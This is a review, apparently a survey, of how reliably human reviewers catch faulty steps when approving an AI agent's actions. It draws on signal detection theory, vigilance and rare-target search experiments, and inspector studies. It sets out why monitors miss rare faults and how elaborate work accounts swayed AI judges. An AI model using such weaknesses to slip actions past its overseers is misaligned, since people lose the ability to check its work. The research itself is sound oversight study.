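# The reliability of human reviewers over very many small checks

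## What a reviewer decides and how the errors are counted

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that does a job through a long series of small actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and uses the result of each to choose the next. *Kimi K2.6*, an April 2026 release announcement from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, describes one such job. The company's model wrote and tuned software for running a small language model on a Mac, and ended with a version about thirteen times as fast as its starting point. The work took more than twelve hours and more than 4,000 tool calls, which are requests to run a command, open a file or use some other program. A person who had to accept or reject every call before it ran would face a decision about every eleven seconds for twelve hours.

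People want such a check because the whole job is often too much to judge. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) notes that a long agent job can be too large and complex for its user to follow. A single step, meaning one small piece of work that a reviewer accepts or rejects, is easier to judge. Someone who cannot tell whether 4,000 actions add up to a correct program may still see that one command deletes the wrong folder. Proposals to split AI work into checkable parts rest on the hope that reviewers can judge single steps, and the check on the whole is then only as good as those judgments.

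A single bad judgment can do serious damage. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, notes that one wrong action in a mostly valid run can set off a chain of consequences, some irreversible. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) likewise describes early errors that compound as later steps depend on them.

Checking step by step also has limits that more care cannot remove. A reviewer who must decide before an action runs cannot see its results, so a step can look fine given everything known at the time and still be a mistake. Some faults lie in how the steps fit together rather than in any single step. Long unattended work also rules out reviewing every action before it executes, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents. The remaining question is how often a reviewer who is present catches a fault that is visible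 in the step.

### Four outcomes and four rates

A step is either faulty or sound, and the reviewer either rejects it or accepts it.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty step | Catch | Miss |
| Sound step | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The miss rate is the share of faulty steps that the reviewer accepts. The detection rate is the share of faulty steps that the reviewer rejects, so the two add up to one. The false alarm rate is the share of sound steps that the reviewer rejects. Prevalence is the share of all steps that are faulty before review.

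An escape is a faulty step that gets through. The expected number of escapes is the number of steps times the prevalence times the miss rate. In a job of 4,000 steps with one fault per 1,000, a reviewer who misses a quarter of the faults lets one through on average. The false alarm rate is not in this formula, but it still matters, because a reviewer can reach a detection rate of 100% by rejecting every step, including the sound ones.

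### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer may miss a fault because the step looked normal, or may notice that the step looked a little odd and let it go. Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s from statistics and the study of the senses, gives a way to tell these cases apart.

The theory assumes that each step leaves the reviewer with a noisy impression of how suspicious it is. Faulty steps look more suspicious on average, but some sound steps look bad and some faulty ones look good, so the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for sound steps and one for faulty steps. The reviewer picks a point on the scale of suspicion and rejects every step above it. Wixted (2026) stresses in *Signal Detection Theory* that errors are real perceptions that noise has pushed away from the facts, so on this account they are not random guesses.

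Two numbers describe the reviewer. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the reviewer cannot tell faulty from sound at all. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off, measured from the point midway between the peaks. A criterion of zero is neutral. A positive one means that the reviewer wants more evidence before calling a step faulty, and a negative one means less. In symbols:

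detection rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Researchers run this backwards: they observe the two rates, convert each into standard deviations (its z-score), and get d′ as z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate) and c as minus the average of the two z-scores.

Suppose a reviewer has d′ = 2, with the peak for sound steps at 0 and the peak for faulty steps at 2. The neutral cut-off is then at 1, one standard deviation from each peak. Above it lie 84% of the faulty curve and 16% of the sound curve, so the reviewer catches 84% of faults and wrongly rejects 16% of sound steps. If the reviewer becomes a little more reluctant to reject and moves the cut-off to 1.5, which is a criterion of 0.5, catches fall to 69% and false alarms to 7%. The miss rate nearly doubles, from 16% to 31%, although the reviewer's ability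 to tell faulty steps from sound ones has not changed.

The table also includes the opposite shift, which is the example used in Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. The table's last column assumes that one step in 1,000 is faulty.

| Criterion (d′ = 2) | Faults caught | Sound steps rejected | False alarms per fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 93% | 31% | about 330 |
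| 0 | 84% | 16% | about 190 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 7% | about 97 |

When faults are this rare, nearly all the work that even a decent reviewer rejects is sound, and the easiest way to avoid these mistaken rejections is to accept more.

The distinction between sensitivity and criterion matters because the remedies differ. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion changes, so the remedies that work are ones that would fail if sensitivity were the problem. They also recall that in 1949 the radiologist Garland pointed out that colleagues sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This was partly because they used different thresholds. Radiologists were later told to go through all the images with a low threshold and then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold.

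Instructions and incentives can shift a reviewer's criterion, but raising d′ usually takes something else, such as training or a better display, because reviewers can't detect what the screen doesn't show. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates whether the relevant cues are accessible to the overseer from whether the overseer can notice them. A measured d′ therefore depends on the kind of fault and the screen as well as the reviewer.

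A reviewer can also miss errors by not looking. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of research on long watches, count this as a separate cause of missed targets and warn that in the data it resembles a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Suppose the reviewer with d′ = 2 and a neutral criterion examines half the steps and accepts the other half unread. Detection drops to 42% and false alarms to 8%. Calculating from those two rates gives a d′ of about 1.2 and a criterion of about 0.8, which would suggest that the reviewer is worse at detecting errors and more reluctant to reject, even though neither has changed for the steps the reviewer examines.

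The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal widths particularly doubtful, and testing it requires graded confidence ratings, which accept-or-reject answers don't provide. Values of d′ from accept-or-reject studies are therefore best read as approximations.

### Why accuracy and approval rates mislead

The percentage of correct decisions, the most familiar score, depends on both sensitivity and criterion. Wixted gives the example of two people in a memory test, one 84% correct and the other 74%. Both have a d′ of about 2, but the second is more willing to answer "yes". The percentage is far more misleading when faults are rare. If one step in 1,000 is faulty, a reviewer who accepts everything unread is right 99.9% of the time, while the careful neutral reviewer of the worked example is right 84% of the time.

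The detection rate alone can mislead as well. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave the reviewer's job to five AI models. Each model judged restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one, with the evidence of the breach always on screen. The researchers varied the account of the work that came with the recommendation, from none at all to a long one that claimed to have verified the very requirement at issue. Pooled detection stayed above 99% throughout. But in the most susceptible model the false alarm rate climbed from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew more elaborate. Judged on faults caught, that model was an excellent reviewer; it was also rejecting nearly everything. (With detection so close to 100% the data fix d′ only loosely, and AI models are no guide to how people would react to the same accounts.)

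The approval rate, the share of all steps that a reviewer accepts, is even weaker evidence, though it is the easiest number for software to record. If 100 of 100,000 steps are faulty and a reviewer approves 97% of the total, the 3,000 rejected steps could include all of the faulty ones or none of them. The approval rate is the same in both cases and the false alarm rate is nearly the same (2.9% and 3.0%), but the miss rate is zero in the first case and 100% in the second.

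The approval rate alone does not indicate how well a reviewer detects faults. Under signal detection theory, at this prevalence and approval rate, a reviewer with d′ = 3 would catch about 87% of the faults, one with d′ = 2 about 54%, one with d′ = 1 about 19%, and one who clicks at random 3%.

A high approval rate is informative only when faults are common. If one step in ten were faulty, a 97% approval rate would mean that at least seven in ten faults had escaped, because the reviewer would have rejected only 3% of the steps. The log does not record how common faults are, so the approval rate alone cannot show how many the reviewer missed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding tool approve 97% of permission prompts. Finding out how often people catch dangerous commands took a separate experiment with such commands slipped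 in, where testers caught 13.6% of them.

Research on human oversight of AI has begun to treat the overseer's task as signal detection, as in Langer, Baum and Schlicker's *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024). *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, do not show where people set their threshold.

### What each kind of study can measure

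In a laboratory task the researchers make the items, so they know which ones are faulty and can set the prevalence, the pace and the length of the session. This makes the laboratory the best setting for finding out what causes misses, but the items tend to be very simple. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) recommend a task in which people watch a stream of images and respond when one stays up for 1,120 milliseconds instead of 800. About one image in ten is a target, which is rare by laboratory standards but a hundred times as common as one in 1,000. They also point to a flaw in many older experiments, which produced hardly any false alarms. If the false alarm rate starts near zero, it can hardly fall, so a stricter criterion looks the same as a loss of sensitivity.

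Planted-defect tests come closer to real work. Researchers insert known faults into the kind of material that reviewers normally handle, such as a program or an aircraft part, and count how many the reviewers find. This gives a true miss rate for those faults, which applies to other faults only to the extent that they resemble the planted ones. The test also gives a false alarm rate only if someone has established that the rest of the material is sound. A small test can also overstate accuracy. When a person gets 25 out of 25, the standard correction that Wixted describes puts the rate at 98%, because the person would probably have made an error in a longer test.

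Records of real reviews, unlike experiments, cover work done under real deadlines and with real stakes, where faults occur at their natural rate. The records show how much reviewers approve, how long they take and which problems they raise. They cannot give a complete count of misses, because a fault that nobody has found looks the same in the record as a sound step. If later failures reveal some of the missed faults, the record gives only a minimum for the miss rate.

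A probability model calculates what a miss rate and a prevalence, both taken from other sources, imply for a long job. For example, if a job of 4,000 steps contains four faulty ones, a reviewer who catches 84% of faults will catch all four only about half the time. That figure assumes that missing one fault does not make the reviewer more likely to miss the next, which is doubtful if the reviewer has stopped reading.

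## Laboratory experiments on long tasks and rare errors

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators on its aircraft were missing German submarines. Mackworth studied the operators' working conditions and then reproduced the job's monotony in a laboratory, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025). Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, describes the resulting Clock Test. People watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface, one step each second, and had to report when it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, so about one movement in a hundred was a target. Over a two-hour watch, detections fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement.

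A half-hour break after the first half-hour fully restored performance. According to Klein and Feltmate, telling people how well they were doing also helped, but urging them to be attentive had no effect. The evidence on urging is mixed. In one version of the test, Mackworth set up a second display on which an aircraft would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, and told people to be on high alert then and to expect more signals. This made no difference. In another version, people waited for a telephone call while they watched the clock. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detections rose sharply when the call came, with a message encouraging them to try harder.

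A call in the middle of the watch worked better than a warning in advance, which failed, though the test can't separate the effect of the interruption from the effect of the words. Another early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe suggests that an interruption may be enough. People who paused for 30 seconds every five minutes lost much less of their accuracy than people who worked straight through.

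### Sensitivity, criterion or inattention

In 1963 two pairs of researchers used signal detection theory to study what declines during a long watch, and they disagreed. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers can tell targets from non-targets as well at the end of a watch as at the start, but require more evidence before reporting a target. J. F. Mackworth (not the Mackworth of the clock test) and Taylor concluded that sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, does fall. Their observers watched for brief pauses in a smoothly moving clock hand. Sensitivity fell even when observers had to choose between alternatives, a procedure in which the amount of evidence they require before reporting a target plays no part.

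Detections did not fall in Broadbent and Gregory's 1963 experiment, as Klein and Feltmate point out, so there was no decline for a stricter criterion to explain. A second experiment two years later, which used a flash every 3.5 seconds and slightly brighter flashes as targets, again showed no loss of sensitivity. In 1963, Jerison and Pickett proposed that observers sometimes stop paying attention to the display altogether.

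For a while, whether people lost sensitivity during a long task seemed to depend on the task. J. F. Mackworth found that sensitivity to brighter flashes fell when the flashes came quickly but held up when they came slowly. In the late 1970s, Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell only when items came fast and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In one of Parasuraman's experiments, people listened to sounds for 45 minutes. Some heard a series of tones and had to pick out the slightly louder ones, which required them to remember the normal loudness. Others heard bursts of noise and had to pick out those that contained a tone, which required no memory. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Only the people doing the memory task at the faster pace lost sensitivity, but detections and false alarms fell in all four groups, as they would if everyone had become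 more reluctant to report a target.

In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them, by an average of about 0.7 standard deviations. This suggested that the loss of sensitivity was much more general than Parasuraman had thought.

The main objection to this conclusion is that, according to Skinner and Giesbrecht, many older experiments produced too few false alarms to distinguish a stricter criterion from a loss of sensitivity. Suppose, for example, that an observer's d′ stays at 3 throughout a session while their criterion becomes stricter, and that each half of the session contains 100 non-targets.

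| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity (d′) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| True criterion | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Targets detected | 69% | 50% |
| False alarms expected | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| False alarms the observer makes | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitivity the researcher calculates | 3.1 | 2.6 |

The true false alarm rate has dropped from about six in a thousand to about one in a thousand, but 100 trials are too few to show this. Nearly half of such observers would make no false alarms in either period. Because the formula for d′ cannot handle a rate of exactly zero, researchers commonly enter half a false alarm for both periods instead. Detections have then fallen while false alarms appear unchanged, so the calculation attributes the whole change to lost sensitivity.

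Thomson and colleagues tested this explanation by giving people a reason to make false alarms. Participants saw a stream of words and responded to any that named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the non-targets were ordinary objects. For the other, some were lures (creatures without four legs), which were as common as the targets. When the researchers counted all responses, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity over time. When they compared only targets with lures, where false alarms were frequent enough to measure, the loss disappeared but the stricter criterion remained. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the older literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree with the critics. The experiment shows that an apparent loss of sensitivity can be an illusion, but it doesn't show that all such losses are.

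A newer method avoids some of the difficulty by varying the strength of the targets and plotting detections against strength. An observer who has stopped looking will miss even the most obvious targets, while one who has become stricter about what counts as a target will still catch those but miss the marginal ones. McCarley and Yamani used this method in 2021 and found a stricter criterion, more lapses of attention and some loss of sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues report that later studies with the same method found only the stricter criterion and the lapses. By 2026 McCarley and Yamani had published another study, with three colleagues, that according to its title found changes in bias, lapses and guessing "but not sensitivity". Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite that study in an editorial and conclude that no single theory accounts for the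 decrement.

Klein and Feltmate think the evidence leaves open the possibility that sensitivity may decline in some tasks, and Parasuraman's fast memory tasks are the most plausible candidates. But the evidence for the stricter criterion and the lapses has held up better under the newer methods.

One explanation of the stricter criterion is that people learn how rare the targets are. They begin by expecting more targets than there are and report too many. As the session goes on, they cut back until the number of reports roughly matches the number of targets. A reanalysis of 30 published studies, which Klein and Feltmate summarise, strongly supported this idea. If it is right, part of what looks like tiredness is an adjustment to how rare targets are, which a rested observer would make too.

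Lapses of attention have two main explanations. One is that attention draws on a limited supply that runs down with use and needs rest to recover. The other is that the supply stays the same, but people gradually use more of it on other thoughts because the task no longer seems worth the effort. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, reasoned that feedback could distinguish between these explanations. If the first is correct, feedback might make people try harder from the start, but it cannot restore the supply, so performance should still decline at the usual rate.

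In one experiment, 595 students did a nine-minute task in which characters flashed up for 40 milliseconds each. They pressed a key when they saw a zero, but not when they saw a D or a backward D. The task had five blocks with ten-second pauses between them. During the pauses, half the students saw their score for the block just finished, calculated as the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, and the rest saw only a countdown. The detection rate fell by about three percentage points per block without scores and by less than one with them. Sensitivity fell by 0.17 per block without scores and by 0.03 with them.

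This is hard to reconcile with a supply that simply runs out, at least over nine minutes. It also fits Mackworth's finding about feedback, although the targets here were far from rare, at one in every six items. However, Robison and colleagues list four earlier experiments in which feedback had no effect, and three in which false feedback helped. The false-feedback results suggest that feedback helps partly by making people feel that someone is keeping count.

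### Rare targets

In the vigilance experiments, targets were usually both brief and rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested the effect of rarity alone. They gave people an artificial version of airport baggage screening, in which they searched for tools against a noisy background, and changed only how often a tool was present. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. These figures come from Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The rise in misses when targets become rare is called the low-prevalence effect.

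If sensitivity stayed the same, a rise from 7% to 30% means that the cut-off for reporting a target moved by about 0.95 standard deviations. People who want to make as few mistakes as possible have good reason to move it. Under signal detection theory, if misses and false alarms are equally bad, the criterion that gives the fewest errors is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where p is the share of items that contain a target. With half the items containing one, the best criterion is zero. With one in a hundred and a d′ of 2, it is 2.3, and an observer who adopted it would catch only about 10% of the targets. The participants of 2005 missed far fewer than that. What makes the low-prevalence effect harmful is that misses and false alarms are usually not equally bad. If a miss were 99 times as costly as a false alarm, the best criterion at one target in a hundred would be back at zero.

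*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) is the largest synthesis of these experiments. It covers 62 effects from 29 publications, each comparing a low prevalence of targets (1% to 30% of trials) with a medium one (40% to 60%). On average, the criterion was much stricter when targets were rare (g = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), but sensitivity did not change reliably (g = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Here g is the difference between two averages as a multiple of the spread in the data, so −1.80 is very large. It is not a value of c, however, and cannot be used in the formulas for detection and false alarm rates.

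The shift did not differ significantly between professionals and novices, or between letters, everyday objects, simulated bags and medical images. There were too few studies of simple shapes to draw conclusions about them. The lack of a significant difference does not prove that expertise gives no protection, but the pooled data contain no evidence that trained searchers escape the effect. Shifts were larger when the gap in prevalence was larger.

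The figure of −1.80 may overstate the shift. Small studies tended to report bigger shifts than large, precise ones, a pattern that often arises when small studies with weak results go unpublished. The researchers also found roughly 140 effects that met their criteria but could use fewer than half, because the rest lacked the necessary data. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports an exception, an experiment in which even novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones, possibly because the task was easy.

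The shift was larger in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right. In these studies, g was about 0.97 further from zero than in studies that gave no feedback, though the interval was wide (0.08 to 1.86). Caruso and colleagues argue that when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was no target, so people learn to expect none. This does not necessarily contradict Robison and colleagues, whose students saw a summary score a few times per session that counted misses and false alarms alike. Caruso and colleagues found no sign that summaries after a block increase the shift, although all six of their estimates came from a single publication.

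Without feedback, the criterion can move the other way. Levari and colleagues asked people to sort items one at a time into categories, then made one category rarer. With no feedback, people began to include items in that category that they would previously have left out. Lyu and colleagues repeated this and showed that adding feedback reversed the effect. In two more practical tasks, spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, the low-prevalence effect appeared with feedback. Without feedback it largely vanished, but people did not broaden the category either.

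### Giving up early and thinking of something else

A stricter criterion can't explain every miss, because people also miss rare targets that they never look at. Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that searchers have one threshold for how much evidence they need to call an item a target and another, the quitting threshold, for how long they search before deciding that nothing is there. People search for less time when targets are rare. Eye-tracking studies have found that people never look at some of the targets they miss, and look straight at others but reject them.

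In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) proposed mind wandering as another cause of misses. Sixty people recruited online each searched 1,420 displays for a T of a given colour among Ls. The T was present in 10% of displays for 27 of them and in 50% for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether they had just been thinking about the search or about something else. It gave no feedback on accuracy, so that learning of an error would not lead people to answer "something else".

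People missed more targets when they said that their minds had wandered. Dewis and colleagues compared statistical models of the misses, and the best-fitting ones included mind wandering but not prevalence, which added little once mind wandering was accounted for. However, the margins between some of the models were small, and a different analysis of the same data did show a direct effect of prevalence. They conclude, more cautiously than their title suggests, that rare targets make minds wander, that wandering causes misses, and that rarity probably also has some effect of its own.

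In the same study, the group with rare targets reported more mind wandering after displays that contained a target, but not clearly more after displays that didn't. The displays came in random order, so people's state of mind beforehand should have been the same for both. The difference may be because finding a target makes people feel they were paying attention. Some of the missed targets would then be causing the reports of mind wandering, instead of the reverse. The study cannot rule this out because it did not randomly assign anyone to be distracted.

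### Attempts to reduce the misses

Many obvious remedies have failed to remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including using an eye tracker to show people which parts of the display they hadn't looked at, showing the display in two halves, and making people wait before answering. Recording people on video made them more accurate in general but did no more for rare targets than for common ones. Letting people correct a hasty answer worked in one early experiment, but other researchers could not reproduce the result, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017).

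One change of instructions eliminated the low-prevalence effect. Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that most resembled a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. But people then pick an item in every display, including those without a target. When another team also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect returned.

Making targets seem more common has worked better. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven measures in 2007, and the only one that raised detection was inserting a short burst of trials in which half the displays contained a target and people received feedback on their answers. Peltier and Becker note that false alarms also rose, which suggests that people became more willing to report a target but no better at telling whether one was present.

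Becker and colleagues compared such a burst with probe trials, in which displays containing a known target appeared one at a time throughout the session. After each probe, the program circled the target. Both methods improved detection of the real targets by about the same amount. In a later experiment, 32 people searched for two rare targets, a T and an O, while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Probes raised detection of the real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant rise in false alarms.

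The lack of a rise in false alarms is weaker evidence against a looser criterion than it seems. A criterion loose enough to produce this gain in detections would raise a false alarm rate of 1% to only about 1.8%. That is about one extra false alarm per person over the 120 displays without a real target, which is easy to miss in a group of 32. The eye movements are more informative. With probes, the share of targets that people missed without looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, while the share they looked at and rejected did not change significantly. People also examined no more items before giving up. The probes seem to have directed people's eyes towards things that resembled the probes.

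A serious limitation of probes is that they may not improve detection of targets they don't contain. In another of the experiments, every probe contained the same one of the two targets, and only detection of that target improved. The method also requires many probes. The eye-tracking experiment used 50 for every 150 real displays, which doubled the share of displays with a target from 20% to 40%. If a reviewer's work contains one fault per 1,000 steps, raising the share of faulty steps even to 10% would take about 110 planted faults for every 1,000 real steps.

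An easier way to try to reduce misses is to give people false feedback about their performance. Schwark and colleagues told searchers, after a fifth of the trials without a target, that they had missed one, and both detections and false alarms increased. Kunar and colleagues showed untrained volunteers 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer. After each block, some participants read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%, whatever their real score. They then missed far fewer cancers than a group without feedback (a difference of 1.6 standard deviations) and made far more false alarms (1.3 standard deviations). Their ability to distinguish images with cancer from those without did not change. In a second experiment, participants read that they were making too many errors of both kinds. False alarms rose, but misses did not fall significantly.

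Appeals to motivation gave mixed results in the same set of studies. Signing a pledge to search carefully reduced misses in a search for letters, with no clear rise in false alarms, but did not reduce misses in mammograms. Reading a passage about the medical importance of the search reduced misses in mammograms, also without a measurable rise in false alarms. Each group had only 20 people, so these results need repeating before anyone relies on them.

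Studies of financial rewards have also had mixed results. Navalpakkam and colleagues found that larger rewards for correct detections could restore performance on rare targets, but two other teams obtained contradictory results. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent had people look for three possible targets that appeared at different rates. When the rarer targets were worth more points, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets were worth the same. Rarity still had more influence than reward, but the points only earned entries in a £25 lottery, and a larger prize might have more effect.

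Differences between people may matter as much as any of these measures. In a study by Schwark and colleagues, three of 40 participants found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. In Peltier and Becker's study of 141 students, five short measures, including visual memory and accuracy when targets were common, accounted for more than half of the variation in accuracy on rare targets. Accuracy on rare targets also correlated strongly (0.79) with how long students searched before deciding that nothing was there.

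### How far the results apply to reviewing AI work

A command waiting for approval stays on the screen, so a person reviewing an AI agent's steps can read it twice. In the clock-watching task, by contrast, the skip of the pointer is gone in a second, and the characters in Robison and colleagues' task lasted 40 milliseconds. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline over time when the signals persist. The sensitivity loss that Parasuraman found depends on fast items and a standard held in memory, so it has little bearing on a reviewer who works at a comfortable pace.

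Being able to look again does not stop people from missing rare errors, though. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes vigilance tasks from screening tasks, in which images remain until the expert moves on. In most of the search experiments, people could also take as long as they wanted, and they still gave up too soon. Requiring an answer, as an approval prompt does, doesn't help much either. Parasuraman's listeners had to rate every sound, and their detections still fell.

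The greatest difference between these experiments and the review of AI work is what people are looking for. Participants in a search experiment know that the target is a T, or have seen examples of the tumours. A reviewer of AI work has no such picture, because a fault might be a wrong file name, a deleted safeguard or a sensible command run at the wrong moment. To find it, the reviewer has to work out what the step would do. Miss rates from letter searches are therefore no guide to how many faulty commands a reviewer would miss. The tendency to become stricter about what counts as a target as targets grow rarer is more likely to carry over, because it appears with such varied materials. The results for probes suggest that planting one sort of fault in a stream of steps may teach reviewers to find only that sort.

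Faults in AI work may also be much rarer than the targets in these experiments. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, and few went below 1%. Within that range, the shift in criterion grew roughly in proportion to the difference in percentage points. If that pattern continued at lower prevalence, a fall from 1% to 0.1% would hardly matter, because it is less than one percentage point. But an observer with a d′ of 2 who followed the formula for fewest errors would raise the criterion by more than 1, a larger shift than the 2005 results imply. The experiments so far do not show which of these two responses people would have.

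The effect may be smaller outside the laboratory because reviewers rarely learn straight away whether a decision was right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that experiments with feedback after every trial overstate the problem for such work. But the effect can occur without feedback. Dewis and colleagues gave their participants none, and they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Reviewers of AI agents may also get informal feedback that is worse than none. After an approval, the agent carries on, usually with no visible harm. If the step was faulty but the damage shows up only later, the reviewer sees the same thing as after a correct approval.

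## Tests of professional inspectors on physical objects and images

Inspecting aircraft, bridges and machine parts resembles reviewing more than searching a screen for letters does, because inspectors look for many kinds of fault at once and often have to judge whether an odd mark matters. Researchers test experienced inspectors on real or realistic items, either planting faults or using a more sensitive method to confirm the faults already there.

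### The figure of 20% to 30%

Writers on inspection often repeat that inspectors err 20% to 30% of the time. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, gives this as the typical rate for most inspection tasks and credits it to Drury and Fox, who edited a 1975 book of papers on industrial quality control. The figure seems to be a summary of factory inspection in general, not the result of one experiment.

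It is unclear which errors the figure counts. See and colleagues apply it to inspection errors overall, and add that misses are much more common than false alarms. But in *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, See compares inspectors with an "industry average" detection rate of 80%, which means a miss rate of 20%.

When faults are uncommon, an inspector can miss many of them and still have a low overall error rate. *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants* (Sanquist and Harrison, 2021) reports that in early studies experienced radiologists missed 30% of abnormal chest X-rays and called 2% of normal ones abnormal. More recent analyses find errors in only 3.5% to 4% of all imaging studies. Radiologists could have reached this lower rate without improving. If one X-ray in 16 is abnormal, a radiologist with the earlier miss and false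 alarm rates is wrong about 3.75% of the time.

See and colleagues also cite a minimum error rate of one in 1,000, from Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook of human error rates. This minimum applies mainly to very simple accept-or-reject tasks, where the inspector knows where to look and a fault is obvious. The usual error rate is 200 to 300 times higher. Most inspectors have to find a mark somewhere on a complicated item and then decide whether it is bad enough to count as a fault.

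*Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control* reports that quality control calculations usually assume a fixed error rate, although many studies show that inspectors' rates of misses and false alarms both change with the quality and complexity of the incoming items.

### Weapon parts, aircraft and bridges

See's comparison comes from an experiment that Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, ran with 82 inspectors from several sites in the weapons industry. They examined 140 precision parts for eight kinds of defect, including tears, creases, fingerprints and misplaced foil. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) describes the parts as small foil tabs used in components on which detonation and safety depend. Inspectors needed at least a year of routine experience inspecting parts to take part, and they trained to 90% accuracy before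 the experiment began. They spent about a minute on each tab.

The inspectors rejected 85% of the defective parts, a miss rate of 15%, but they also rejected 35% of the good ones. In signal detection theory, those rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 and a criterion of about −0.3, which means the inspectors leaned towards rejecting parts. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have missed 24% of the defective parts, well within the usual range. They missed fewer defects than the industry average mainly because they were more willing to reject parts, including good ones.

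In See's preliminary results, accuracy also varied widely by type of defect, from about 10% for some types to about 90% for others. Some defects required a fine judgment, such as whether the size of a fold in the foil was acceptable.

The US Federal Aviation Administration tested 12 inspectors from four airlines for its *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996). Each inspector spent two days on ten tasks, nine of them on a Boeing 737 that had flown from 1968 to 1991. In the tenth, they looked for cracks around the rivets of test panels that imitated joints in the aircraft's skin. One of the aircraft tasks included checking 98 tie-clips, small fittings in the cabin roof, 24 of which were cracked. The researchers had confirmed those cracks with an eddy-current test, which uses electric currents to find flaws in metal.

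The following rates are calculated from the FAA's counts.

| Items | Known faults | Average caught | Range between inspectors | Sound places reported as cracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test panels | 117 | 46% | 19% to 66% | 3% |
| Tie-clips | 24 | 70% | 50% to 88% | 4% |
| Other flaws on the aircraft | 64 | 41% | 16% to 53% | not counted |

Only the result for the tie-clips is close to the familiar 20% to 30%. The figure for other flaws is probably too favourable, because most of the flaws on the list are cracks that at least one of the 12 inspectors had found. But the FAA points out that many of the cracks were smaller than those that manufacturers and airlines rely on inspectors to find, so the misses don't measure how safe aircraft are. The false alarms were also less serious than they look, because inspectors often said they would ask for an eddy-current test of the spot before anyone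 repaired it.

Some misses are harder to excuse because the inspectors' written instructions identified where to look. Two of the 12 inspectors missed a crack that they could have seen by looking straight up, in a place the instructions described as typical for cracks. Seven missed another crack whose location appeared in a diagram in the instructions, though other parts of the aircraft partly hid the crack.

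For *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I* (2001), the US Federal Highway Administration had 49 bridge inspectors from 25 states carry out ten tasks on seven bridges. In a routine inspection, they rated the condition of parts such as the deck on a scale from 0 to 9. A single part received up to five different ratings. The researchers estimated that 68% of ratings would fall within one point of the average and 95% within two. Such ratings help determine which bridges get federal money for renovation, so whether a bridge near a cut-off qualifies could depend on who inspects it.

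The inspectors also did in-depth inspections, which are meant to find specific defects such as weld cracks. The researchers concluded that inspectors using only their eyes were unlikely to find those defects, and might find nothing beyond what a routine inspection would. In one of the tasks, more thorough inspectors were more likely to find weld cracks.

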